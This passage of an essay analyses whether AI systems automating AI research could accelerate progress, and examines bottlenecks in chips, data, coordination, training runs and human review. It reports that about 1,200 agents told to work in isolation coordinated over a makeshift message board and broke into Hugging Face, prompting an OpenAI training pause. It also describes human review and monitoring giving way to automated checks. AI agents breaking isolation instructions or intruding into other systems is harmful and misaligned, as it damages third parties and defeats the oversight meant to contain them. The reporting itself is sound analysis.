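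This conclusion assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it. A ten-minute judgement about which research direction to pursue may be harder to automate than a week of programming. If some tasks cannot be automated whatever the horizon, α and the ceiling both stop rising. The table suggests that an unautomated remainder of 1 percent would still permit at least a hundredfold increase in research output, but a remainder of 30 percent at a σ of 0 would permit only about a threefold increase. Tadepalli also leaves out experiments, so a full account would have to include the limit they impose.

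### Data

Training data could be another fixed input. Chan and colleagues say that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced the need for human-written data by training models on their own successful attempts. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can change a program, run it and measure the result. But running it takes chips, so the method partly replaces the need for data with a need for more computing. In fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory, data could remain the tighter limit.

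### Ways around the limit

The most direct way around a chip shortage is to run smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, a company that can reliably predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. A one-time improvement like this raises the ceiling on research effort without removing it. But if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, the number of useful experiments could grow along with A, and the ceiling would keep rising. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve these extrapolations.

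The results of Gundlach and colleagues are evidence both for and against this possibility. They recovered a large part of the historical gain by extrapolating from small models, but they already knew which inventions had succeeded. They warn that an invention that matters greatly at large scale may look modest in a small experiment, and that some might even look harmful. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore overlook an invention as important as the Transformer.

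AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But if one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, perfect prediction would make the same chips at most ten times as productive, unless it also led researchers to better ideas.

The remaining option is more and better chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study loops that run through the rest of the economy, in which advances in one research field help others and higher output pays for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They find that this result holds despite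 bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Growth would not literally become infinite, but the mechanism is plausible, so it is reasonable to assume a fixed stock of chips over months but not over decades.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the total stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at four to five times a year since 2010, though they caution that data on models released since 2024 are scarce. If both rates continued for three years, the stock of chips would be about 36 times as large by September 2029, and the largest training runs would use 64 to 125 times as much computing. Unless runs also lasted longer, each would occupy a share of the world's chips about two to three and a half times as large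 as now, and that share cannot grow indefinitely.

These are extrapolations of past growth, and Cunningham and colleagues say that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually constrain it. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, close to the growth in chips, but they pay for much of their computing with investors' money. If investors lost confidence, purchases could slow well before electricity ran short. Gundlach and colleagues list energy, chip supply chains and regulation as possible limits. They expect any of these to slow software as well as hardware if software gains depend on scale.

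Continued growth in chips would help less if experiments have to be as large as the largest training runs. A company whose chips and largest training run both triple every year can complete no more experiments of that size than before. To complete more, it would have to increase its research compute faster than the size of its training runs.

New chips also arrive slowly. Factories and data centres take years to build, as Chan and colleagues point out, while software could double in months. A company undergoing a software takeoff could buy chips from competitors or rent them from cloud providers, but the total supply would depend mostly on construction started before the takeoff.

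## Coordination costs and work that cannot be done in parallel

A company with enough chips to run a million AI researchers would also need a million useful tasks for them to do at the same time. Otherwise some would repeat each other's work, some would spend their time reading messages, and some would wait for a colleague's result. These losses depend on the current number of researchers, so they rise as soon as the workforce grows. They are therefore the closest counterpart in AI research to Doppler broadening, which depends on the fuel's current temperature and acts almost at once.

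Both effects are also reversible. A company that halves its research workforce has less to coordinate the next day, just as fuel regains reactivity as it cools.

### From Brooks's law to λ

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need time to learn the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 people and 3,160 for 80.

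Suppose everyone in a group works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it keeping up with each colleague. Ten people lose 4.5 hours each and do 355 hours of useful work in total. Forty people do 820 hours, the most a group of any size can do. Eighty people have only half an hour left each and do 40 hours in total, as much as one person working alone.

Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out that the number of pairs measures how much communication is possible, which may be far more than actually happens. If the 80 people each deal only with one coordinator, there are 80 links, but at half an hour a week each they fill the coordinator's 40-hour week. A bigger group needs several layers of coordinators, and information takes longer to pass through them.

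Duplicated work is a separate cost. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random without asking the others. On average, ten researchers try 9.6 different ideas, a hundred try 63, and a thousand try nearly all 100. With perfect coordination, a hundred researchers could try every idea, and another 900 would have no new ones to try.

The exponent λ in the growth equation covers all these losses. If λ is 0.6, each doubling of the workforce makes progress 52 percent faster, and a thousand times as many researchers make it 63 times as fast. But the equation holds λ constant as the workforce grows, so λ, like a constant β, is not a counterpart to Doppler broadening.

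Coordination costs would act like Doppler feedback if λ fell as the workforce grew, as it does in the example of the 100 ideas. Going from 10 researchers to 100 multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6 (λ ≈ 0.8), while going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.6 (λ ≈ 0.2). Past growth is a poor guide to whether λ would fall in AI research, because automation could enlarge the workforce far beyond anything in the historical data.

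### A ceiling on useful researchers

In the usual growth models, each extra researcher may add less than the last, but enough of them can still make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do identical work are hardly more useful than one, because a second copy of the same paper adds nothing.

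Trammell gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet the usual equation implies that if 100 engineers would need a year and λ is 0.6, then 7.4 billion engineers, somewhat fewer than the number of people alive, could do the job in ten minutes.

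To fix this, Trammell adds a second input, parallelization technology, which consists of the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once and the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents. At any moment, useful research effort is the smaller of the raw effort and the amount that the parallelization technology can handle. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that this could change if automation multiplies their number very quickly.

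In Trammell's analysis, the outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual explosion follows. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

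To illustrate these cases with the growth equation, let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.4, so that r is 2. Suppose that the first doubling of software quality, A, takes 4.5 months and that the ceiling limits research from the start.

| Rise in the ceiling each time A doubles | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 76 percent | ten times faster after 17 months |
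| 1.7 times | 87 percent | ten times faster after 31 months |
| 1.4 times | the same | constant |
| none | 132 percent | falling |

The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases. Useful research effort never grows in this case, but A still rises without limit, eventually as about the 2.5th power of elapsed time. In this model, coordination costs can slow progress, but they don't limit how high capability can rise.

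Trammell's argument limits what can be concluded from the published estimates of r. If software quality has grown more slowly than research effort, so that r is below 1, an explosion on fixed inputs fails with or without a ceiling. If it has grown faster, an explosion also requires the ceiling to rise quickly enough, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how quickly it rises. AI agents could work on better coordination tools, but he notes that this research would face the same constraints as any other. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially as a guide to its timing.

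### Training runs and other steps that have to wait

Even perfectly coordinated researchers would have to wait for some results. Trammell says experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations cannot begin until earlier ones have finished. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the technology improves, for example with faster chips.

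Researchers cannot run every possible experiment at once. If each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

The most important serial step in AI development appears to be the training run of a large model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the effect of such a step. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n times as many workers share the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

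1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

which cannot exceed 1/s. Suppose a company takes a year to develop a model, including three months of training. With 16 times as many researchers sharing the other nine months, the cycle takes a little over three and a half months, which is 3.4 times as fast. With an unlimited number it takes three months, or four times as fast. This is the floor on generation time that Ord describes.

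A larger workforce could still make each generation of models a bigger advance on the last, even if the generations arrived no faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, also cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, in which extra workers take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same job sooner. While one model trains, a million AI researchers could prepare far more improvements for the next model than a thousand people could.

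More efficient training could also shorten the wait by reducing the computing a system needs to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes like these would hold progress back.

Discoveries can also depend on one another. Two teams could have found two improvements at the same time if the improvements work equally well in either order, but an improvement that helps only once an earlier one is in place has to come second. Testing every improvement in a single program's recorded history, separately and in combination, could show how common each kind is.

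### Experiments with teams of AI agents

To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small open-source language-model program, train more efficiently. The design has to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem as work continues. Experimenters could then look for the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and test whether better coordination tools raise that size.

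*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the total computing budget equal. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Across all tasks and team types, teams scored 0.3 percent lower on average.

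The tasks explain much of this difference. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft requires finding the recipe, laying out the blocks and crafting the wall, in that order. The teams had separate agents research the recipe, check the inventory and make the wall, although a single agent could do it all in three turns.

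Communication also grew quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. By extrapolation, ten agents would take 157 turns, compared with about 7 for one. In separate tests with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven. A stronger Google model, in teams without a coordinator, did best with fewer.

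Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. Their statistical evidence is less clear. Systems score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher, and this result passes their strictest check. Their direct measure of whether extra agents help less on such tasks does not pass. In 94 percent of cases on two of the six sets of tasks, however, the threshold correctly indicated whether extra agents would help.

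Comparing teams with single agents on an equal budget also makes the teams look worse than they would in a takeoff. Suppose ten agents, each with a tenth of the budget, do as well as one agent with all of it. The experimenters would report no gain from the team, but if the ten worked simultaneously, they would finish in about a tenth of the time, which is what a λ of 1 means.

This may have happened in a test by Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. In one task, much like the one Trammell proposes, agents improved a program that trains a small language model in five minutes. For the same total spending, four agents working separately did as well on average as one. On the other three tasks, the four did 10 to 21 percent better than one.

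Even so, most groups stalled well before the money ran out. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agents' growing records of their own past attempts, which made their changes smaller and more cautious. Before its first reset, a team of four went from editing about 150 lines at a time to about 30. Clearing a stalled team's records and restarting it from its best solution raised its score by 9.2 percent, while letting it carry on raised the score by 1.4 percent and cost more. So a team that seems to have reached its maximum useful size may instead have a problem that is fairly easy to fix.

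The experiments in *AIRA_2* (2026) are a better guide to λ because each agent had its own chip, so larger groups used more computing in the same time. The agents entered 30 machine-learning competitions designed for people. The table gives their average position on the leaderboards, where 100 is the best.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
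| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents scored as much in 3 hours as one agent did in 24, so they worked about eight times as fast. Eight agents scored three points more than four after 3 hours and almost no more later. The standard errors were nearly four points, so none of these differences is reliable. The flattening might be the ceiling that Trammell has in mind, but each extra point is also harder to win near the top of a leaderboard, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

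Eight agents that started every attempt from scratch scored 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly better than the single agent. The eight agents in the table, which built on a shared pool of solutions, scored 76.0. Sharing solutions therefore raised the score more than adding seven agents and their chips did.

Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents, on eight web applications. The number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. Each application was the same size whatever the team, so a perfect division of labour would have kept the total constant. The total rose throughout, which suggests that even small teams spent some of their effort on coordination or repetition. The token counts don't measure whether larger teams finished sooner or built better applications.

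### Copies that share what they know

Human teams coordinate slowly partly because people join with different knowledge and can share it only by talking or writing. Trammell points out that AI researchers may avoid much of this. New copies of a model can start with identical weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and working context, and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. He also presumes they will not be tempted to leave and found a competitor. He expects replacing human researchers with machines could greatly raise the number who can usefully work together, but he thinks this would be a one-time increase to a new, higher limit.

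In the earlier example of the 40-hour week, such a jump could cut the time needed to keep up with a colleague from half an hour a week to 18 seconds. The best group size would then rise from about 40 to about 4,000, and the maximum useful work a group can do would rise a hundredfold. A company with millions of AI researchers would still be far above that size unless it also limited who communicates with whom or kept cutting communication time.

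Some evidence suggests that AI agents benefit from working together on research. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles that shared their experience wrote programs for graphics chips with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less delay than those written by agents working independently. The agents in *ENPIRE* (2026) each controlled a robot and copied successful training methods from one another, and larger groups found a good method much sooner.

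Chan and colleagues describe a much larger, unplanned case from 2026. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Large groups of agents can evidently organise themselves without a system designed for it, which counts against a ceiling of about eight. The incident does not show how efficiently the agents divided the work.

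However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. In the example of the 100 ideas, a thousand identical researchers who never communicated might all choose the same one, which would be far worse than choosing at random. Trammell suggests that an Einstein and a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

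Mixing today's models does not achieve this. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues on web-browsing tasks, teams with a coordinator that mixed different models scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute mostly to the stronger model in the mix.

### Work that waits for reviewers

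Somebody also has to check finished work and combine it with everything else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this work was done as AI use grew. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set a target of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year, measured as code changes merged per engineer each month.

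By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI, and most of the rest to company-wide trends. The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

Changes then took longer to go from the first piece of code to a final decision. He and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile time rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. The delay looks a little like xenon poisoning, because a queue also depends on past output. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and developers submit 110, then after 20 weeks 200 changes are waiting, and each new one waits two weeks. If submissions drop to 90, the queue takes another 20 weeks to clear.

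Xenon decays by itself, and its effect on a running reactor has a maximum, whereas a queue of changes awaiting review grows while submissions arrive faster than reviewers can handle them and shrinks only when reviewers have time to spare. If every change needs a human reviewer, a company can't merge work faster than its reviewers approve it, however much its AI systems write.

Output at this company kept rising, so the queue did not clear in the way that xenon does. For changes that received a human review with written comments, the 90 percent time was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall time fell because the share of changes reviewed that way dropped from 39 to 21 percent. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. More AI output came with more AI reviewing, much as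 a higher neutron flux destroys xenon faster.

The company had got round the limit by relaxing a safeguard, as the operators did at Chernobyl. The consequences look mild so far. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a fix within two weeks. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

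A company whose AI systems were improving themselves could keep a rule that people must review every change, which would limit the speed of improvement to the speed of review. But it would have a much stronger reason to drop the rule than this company did, because it would lose more progress with each week of waiting as improvement sped up.

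## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about the strength of the loop

AI systems now do enough AI research for people to try to measure the loop directly. The fullest attempt is the September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that the loop has a little over half the strength it would need to accelerate with chips and staff held fixed. The data are poor, though, and replacing one input with another published value raises the estimate above that threshold.

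### Once around the loop

The calibration follows a small improvement in software quality, A, around the loop. Better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort improves the software again. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. The loop's strength is the product of the three elasticities, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. If AI did all the research, effort would rise in proportion to A, so the first two elasticities would multiply to 1 and only the third, r, would matter. People still do much of the work, so all three need estimating.

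For the first step, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. They estimate that 1 percent more training compute adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, and they assume that 1 percent better software does the same. For the last step, they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r about 1.

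The middle step, from capability to research effort, is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be. If 1 percent better software adds 0.065 points, each point has to add about 15 percent to research effort for the loop to return the full 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

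The real gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code by itself. Studies at that time could not establish that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Starting from no speedup, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

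At 9 percent per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. Like Fermi's pile before it became critical, the loop would multiply gains from outside by about 2.3 but could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

The same arithmetic gives a loop strength for other reports of how much AI helps.

| Gain in productivity over the 16 points | Where the figure comes from | Gain per point, as a continuous rate | Strength of the loop |
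|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | METR survey of technical workers, low end | 2.1 percent | 0.14 |
| 2 times | the same survey, high end | 4.3 percent | 0.28 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff's own estimate | 8.7 percent | 0.56 |
| 8 times | code merged per Anthropic engineer | 13 percent | 0.84 |
| 12 times | no report this high | 15.5 percent | 1.01 |

Even the code count leaves the loop below its threshold, and that count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. The staff's fourfold estimate is probably too high as well, since Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. That estimate was also for Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that sets the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues add that research output tends to rise by less than the speed of the human tasks that AI helps with.

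However, 9 percent is an average, and they think the gain per point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite this calibration as their evidence, so theirs is not an independent estimate.

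### Inputs that could change the answer

The value of r depends on how fast software is improving. Besides the threefold yearly gain, Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers everything developers do to improve a model, including work after its main training. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already be strong enough to accelerate.

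The index can be used to roughly check the estimates of software progress. At 0.065 points for each percent, a threefold yearly gain in software adds about 7 points a year, and four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds another 9 or 10. The total is close to the 15.5 points a year at which scores were rising before Mythos Preview. A tenfold gain in software would bring the total to about 25 points a year, so the lower estimate fits better, although data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

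Faster growth in research effort would move the threshold the other way. The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs its coding agents has risen a hundredfold, which suggests that effort is now more than tripling each year. If effort grew ninefold a year while software still tripled, r would be 0.5, and each point would have to add about 31 percent.

The assumption that better software and more computing raise the score equally may also be wrong. If many inventions help only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, software gains would add less once the number of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to the level that the training compute can exploit, after which capability stalls until more chips arrive. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that need scale because they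 always had more chips coming, and that AI researchers confined to fixed chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

Two of the nine economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It suggests that the loop was not far above its threshold in mid-2026, but it cannot reliably show that the loop was below the threshold.

### What the AI companies report

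The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale, devised by Epoch AI, runs from AL0 for no AI involvement to AL5 for AI working with no person in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

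To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Mistakes that the copies share could therefore go unnoticed.

The share of tasks that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead, and people spend time supervising the tasks it does lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes the company's research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

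This is compatible with a fourfold gain for individual researchers, because the company's progress also depends on chips and experiments. Anthropic has estimated that productivity would have to rise about fortyfold, roughly ten times the gain it observes, to double its overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses doubt about this estimate and gives a guess that making labour about five times as fast would be enough. If the relation is a power law, a fourfold gain speeds up progress 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times on Redwood's guess. Better surveys of staff would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much research depends on labour.

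AI models have improved rapidly but unevenly on tests of particular skills. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves.

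Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher did 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. The models did better in only about 20 percent of those.

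OpenAI's debugging tests point to a similar gap. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the companies' published results, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a much newer system, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. If people still have to do this debugging while AI speeds up the rest of the work, debugging will take up a growing share of the time.

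### What the capability index shows

Epoch AI's index depends less on companies' judgements of themselves. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

This acceleration came too early for the loop to explain it. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and until then AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The clearest acceleration on record therefore probably came from a new training approach.

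In Anthropic's version of the index, scores then rose along a straight line until Mythos Preview. Each point represents the same percentage gain in effective computing, so a straight line means constant speed. AI companies roughly tripled their staff and chips each year to maintain that speed. Needing more inputs each year for the same speed is a sign of diminishing returns, the only limiting effect already clear in the data.

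Mythos Preview broke the pattern in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, estimates that the model scored about 8 points more than one released two months earlier, a gain that had usually taken about six months. Anthropic's estimates of the new trend depend on where the old one is assumed to end. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if the break comes at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6. Because the estimate more than doubles when the break moves by one model, it does not yet establish a new trend.

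The jump may also have little to do with feedback. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of models. If so, progress might fall back towards its earlier pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's score to the scale of Epoch AI's public scores and found a smaller jump, although the post says his conversion may contain errors.

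In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method that month, so comparisons of scores across that date need to use the same version of the index.

### What each limit would look like

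Besides shortages of computing and data, Cunningham and colleagues list other ways an acceleration could fizzle out. AI agents could use up the easy optimisations, AI could get better at the narrow skill of improving algorithms without gaining broader abilities, or political opposition could intervene. Each of these limits, and the coordination problems described earlier, would show up differently in measurements.

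| Limit | Trace in a company's records |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each doubling of software quality takes more effort than the last, even when chips and reviewers are plentiful |
| Shortage of chips | Agents sit idle waiting for experiments, and extra chips help much more than extra agents |
| Coordination costs | Output per agent falls as teams grow and recovers when they shrink |
| Human review | Finished work piles up, and the time from first draft to approval lengthens |
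| Long training runs | The gap between model generations stops shrinking, though each generation may bring a larger gain |
| Narrow progress | Scores on coding and optimisation keep rising while results on ordinary work lag |

METR has found the first trace on a small scale. It had AI agents try to make NanoGPT, the program in Trammell's proposed test, train faster, and compared their cost with that of human contributors, whose work came to roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, but if it is typical, spending more on agents soon stops helping. That would weaken a second loop, in which AI makes AI cheaper to run and so increases the number of agents.

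Evidence of a chip shortage is more ambiguous. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas than it has the capacity to pursue, but it doesn't say whether it is short of chips or people. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

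The survey is unlikely to show whether researchers are good or poor substitutes for computing. In the earlier table, doubling the number of researchers gives fairly similar results in both cases, and few managers could tell them apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the cases much better, but managers have no experience of such a change.

Human review is the bottleneck with the clearest evidence so far. Anthropic reports that review became a new bottleneck as the company produced more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Monitoring has also shifted toward automation. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at once in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 a week reached a person. If each flagged transcript took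 ten minutes to read, reading them all would occupy more than 400 people full time. A short queue for human review may therefore mean only that people check very little. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code that people reviewed also fell.

Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending among staff, experiments, data and running AI agents, which is the information the calibration most needs. Anthropic has published a different breakdown, in which safety work took about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12 percent of the part that AI drives.

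### A weak loop or a loop held back

Even complete data on the speed of progress would not show what limits the loop. Imagine two companies in which each point on the index adds 9 percent to research effort. In the first, AI is only good enough to help with some of the work. In the second, each point would add 20 percent if the extra output didn't have to wait for reviewers. Both loops have a measured strength of 0.56, and both companies progress at the same rate. If the second company hired more reviewers or stopped requiring review, the strength of its loop would rise to 1.3 and its progress would start to accelerate.

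Reactors have the same ambiguity. A reactor held at steady power by its hot fuel has a k of 1, and so does a cold one balanced with control rods. Engineers can't tell from the power reading alone that the first would gain reactivity if it cooled. They know this because they measure the coefficients separately, changing one condition at a time.

Companies could do something similar by relaxing one limit for a few teams, such as giving them more chips or faster review, and recording whether their output jumps. A large jump would mean that this limit was holding the loop back. The result would apply only to the present level of A, for the reason Ord gives about local measurements.

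Growth in outside inputs makes the loop even harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 summaries, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The threshold applies to a loop with fixed inputs, and no leading company has held its inputs fixed long enough for anyone to observe such a loop.

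### Pauses as control rods

Some slowdowns are deliberate. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The pause resembles a control rod because people chose to impose it and could choose to lift it. It also required someone to detect a problem and act, whereas diminishing returns or a shortage of chips would slow research even if nobody noticed a problem.

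The automatic safety rod in Fermi's pile was an intermediate case, since people chose its setting in advance and the device then acted without them. AI companies or governments could make similar arrangements. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides disputes. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a company pausing alone mostly changes which company leads.

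There is little agreement on whether to go further. Ghaffary reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, and that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Local opposition has also acted as a brake. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Such decisions will distort later measurements. A company that stops training for two weeks in a 13-week quarter loses about 15 percent of its training time. That is far more than the 2 or 3 percent error that the earlier example allowed for telling a short-lived acceleration from a long one after six months. If the company's agents keep preparing improvements during the pause, the next model may improve by an unusually large amount, which would look like a strengthening loop. Keeping a finished model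 private could flatten a public index even while the company's internal progress continued.

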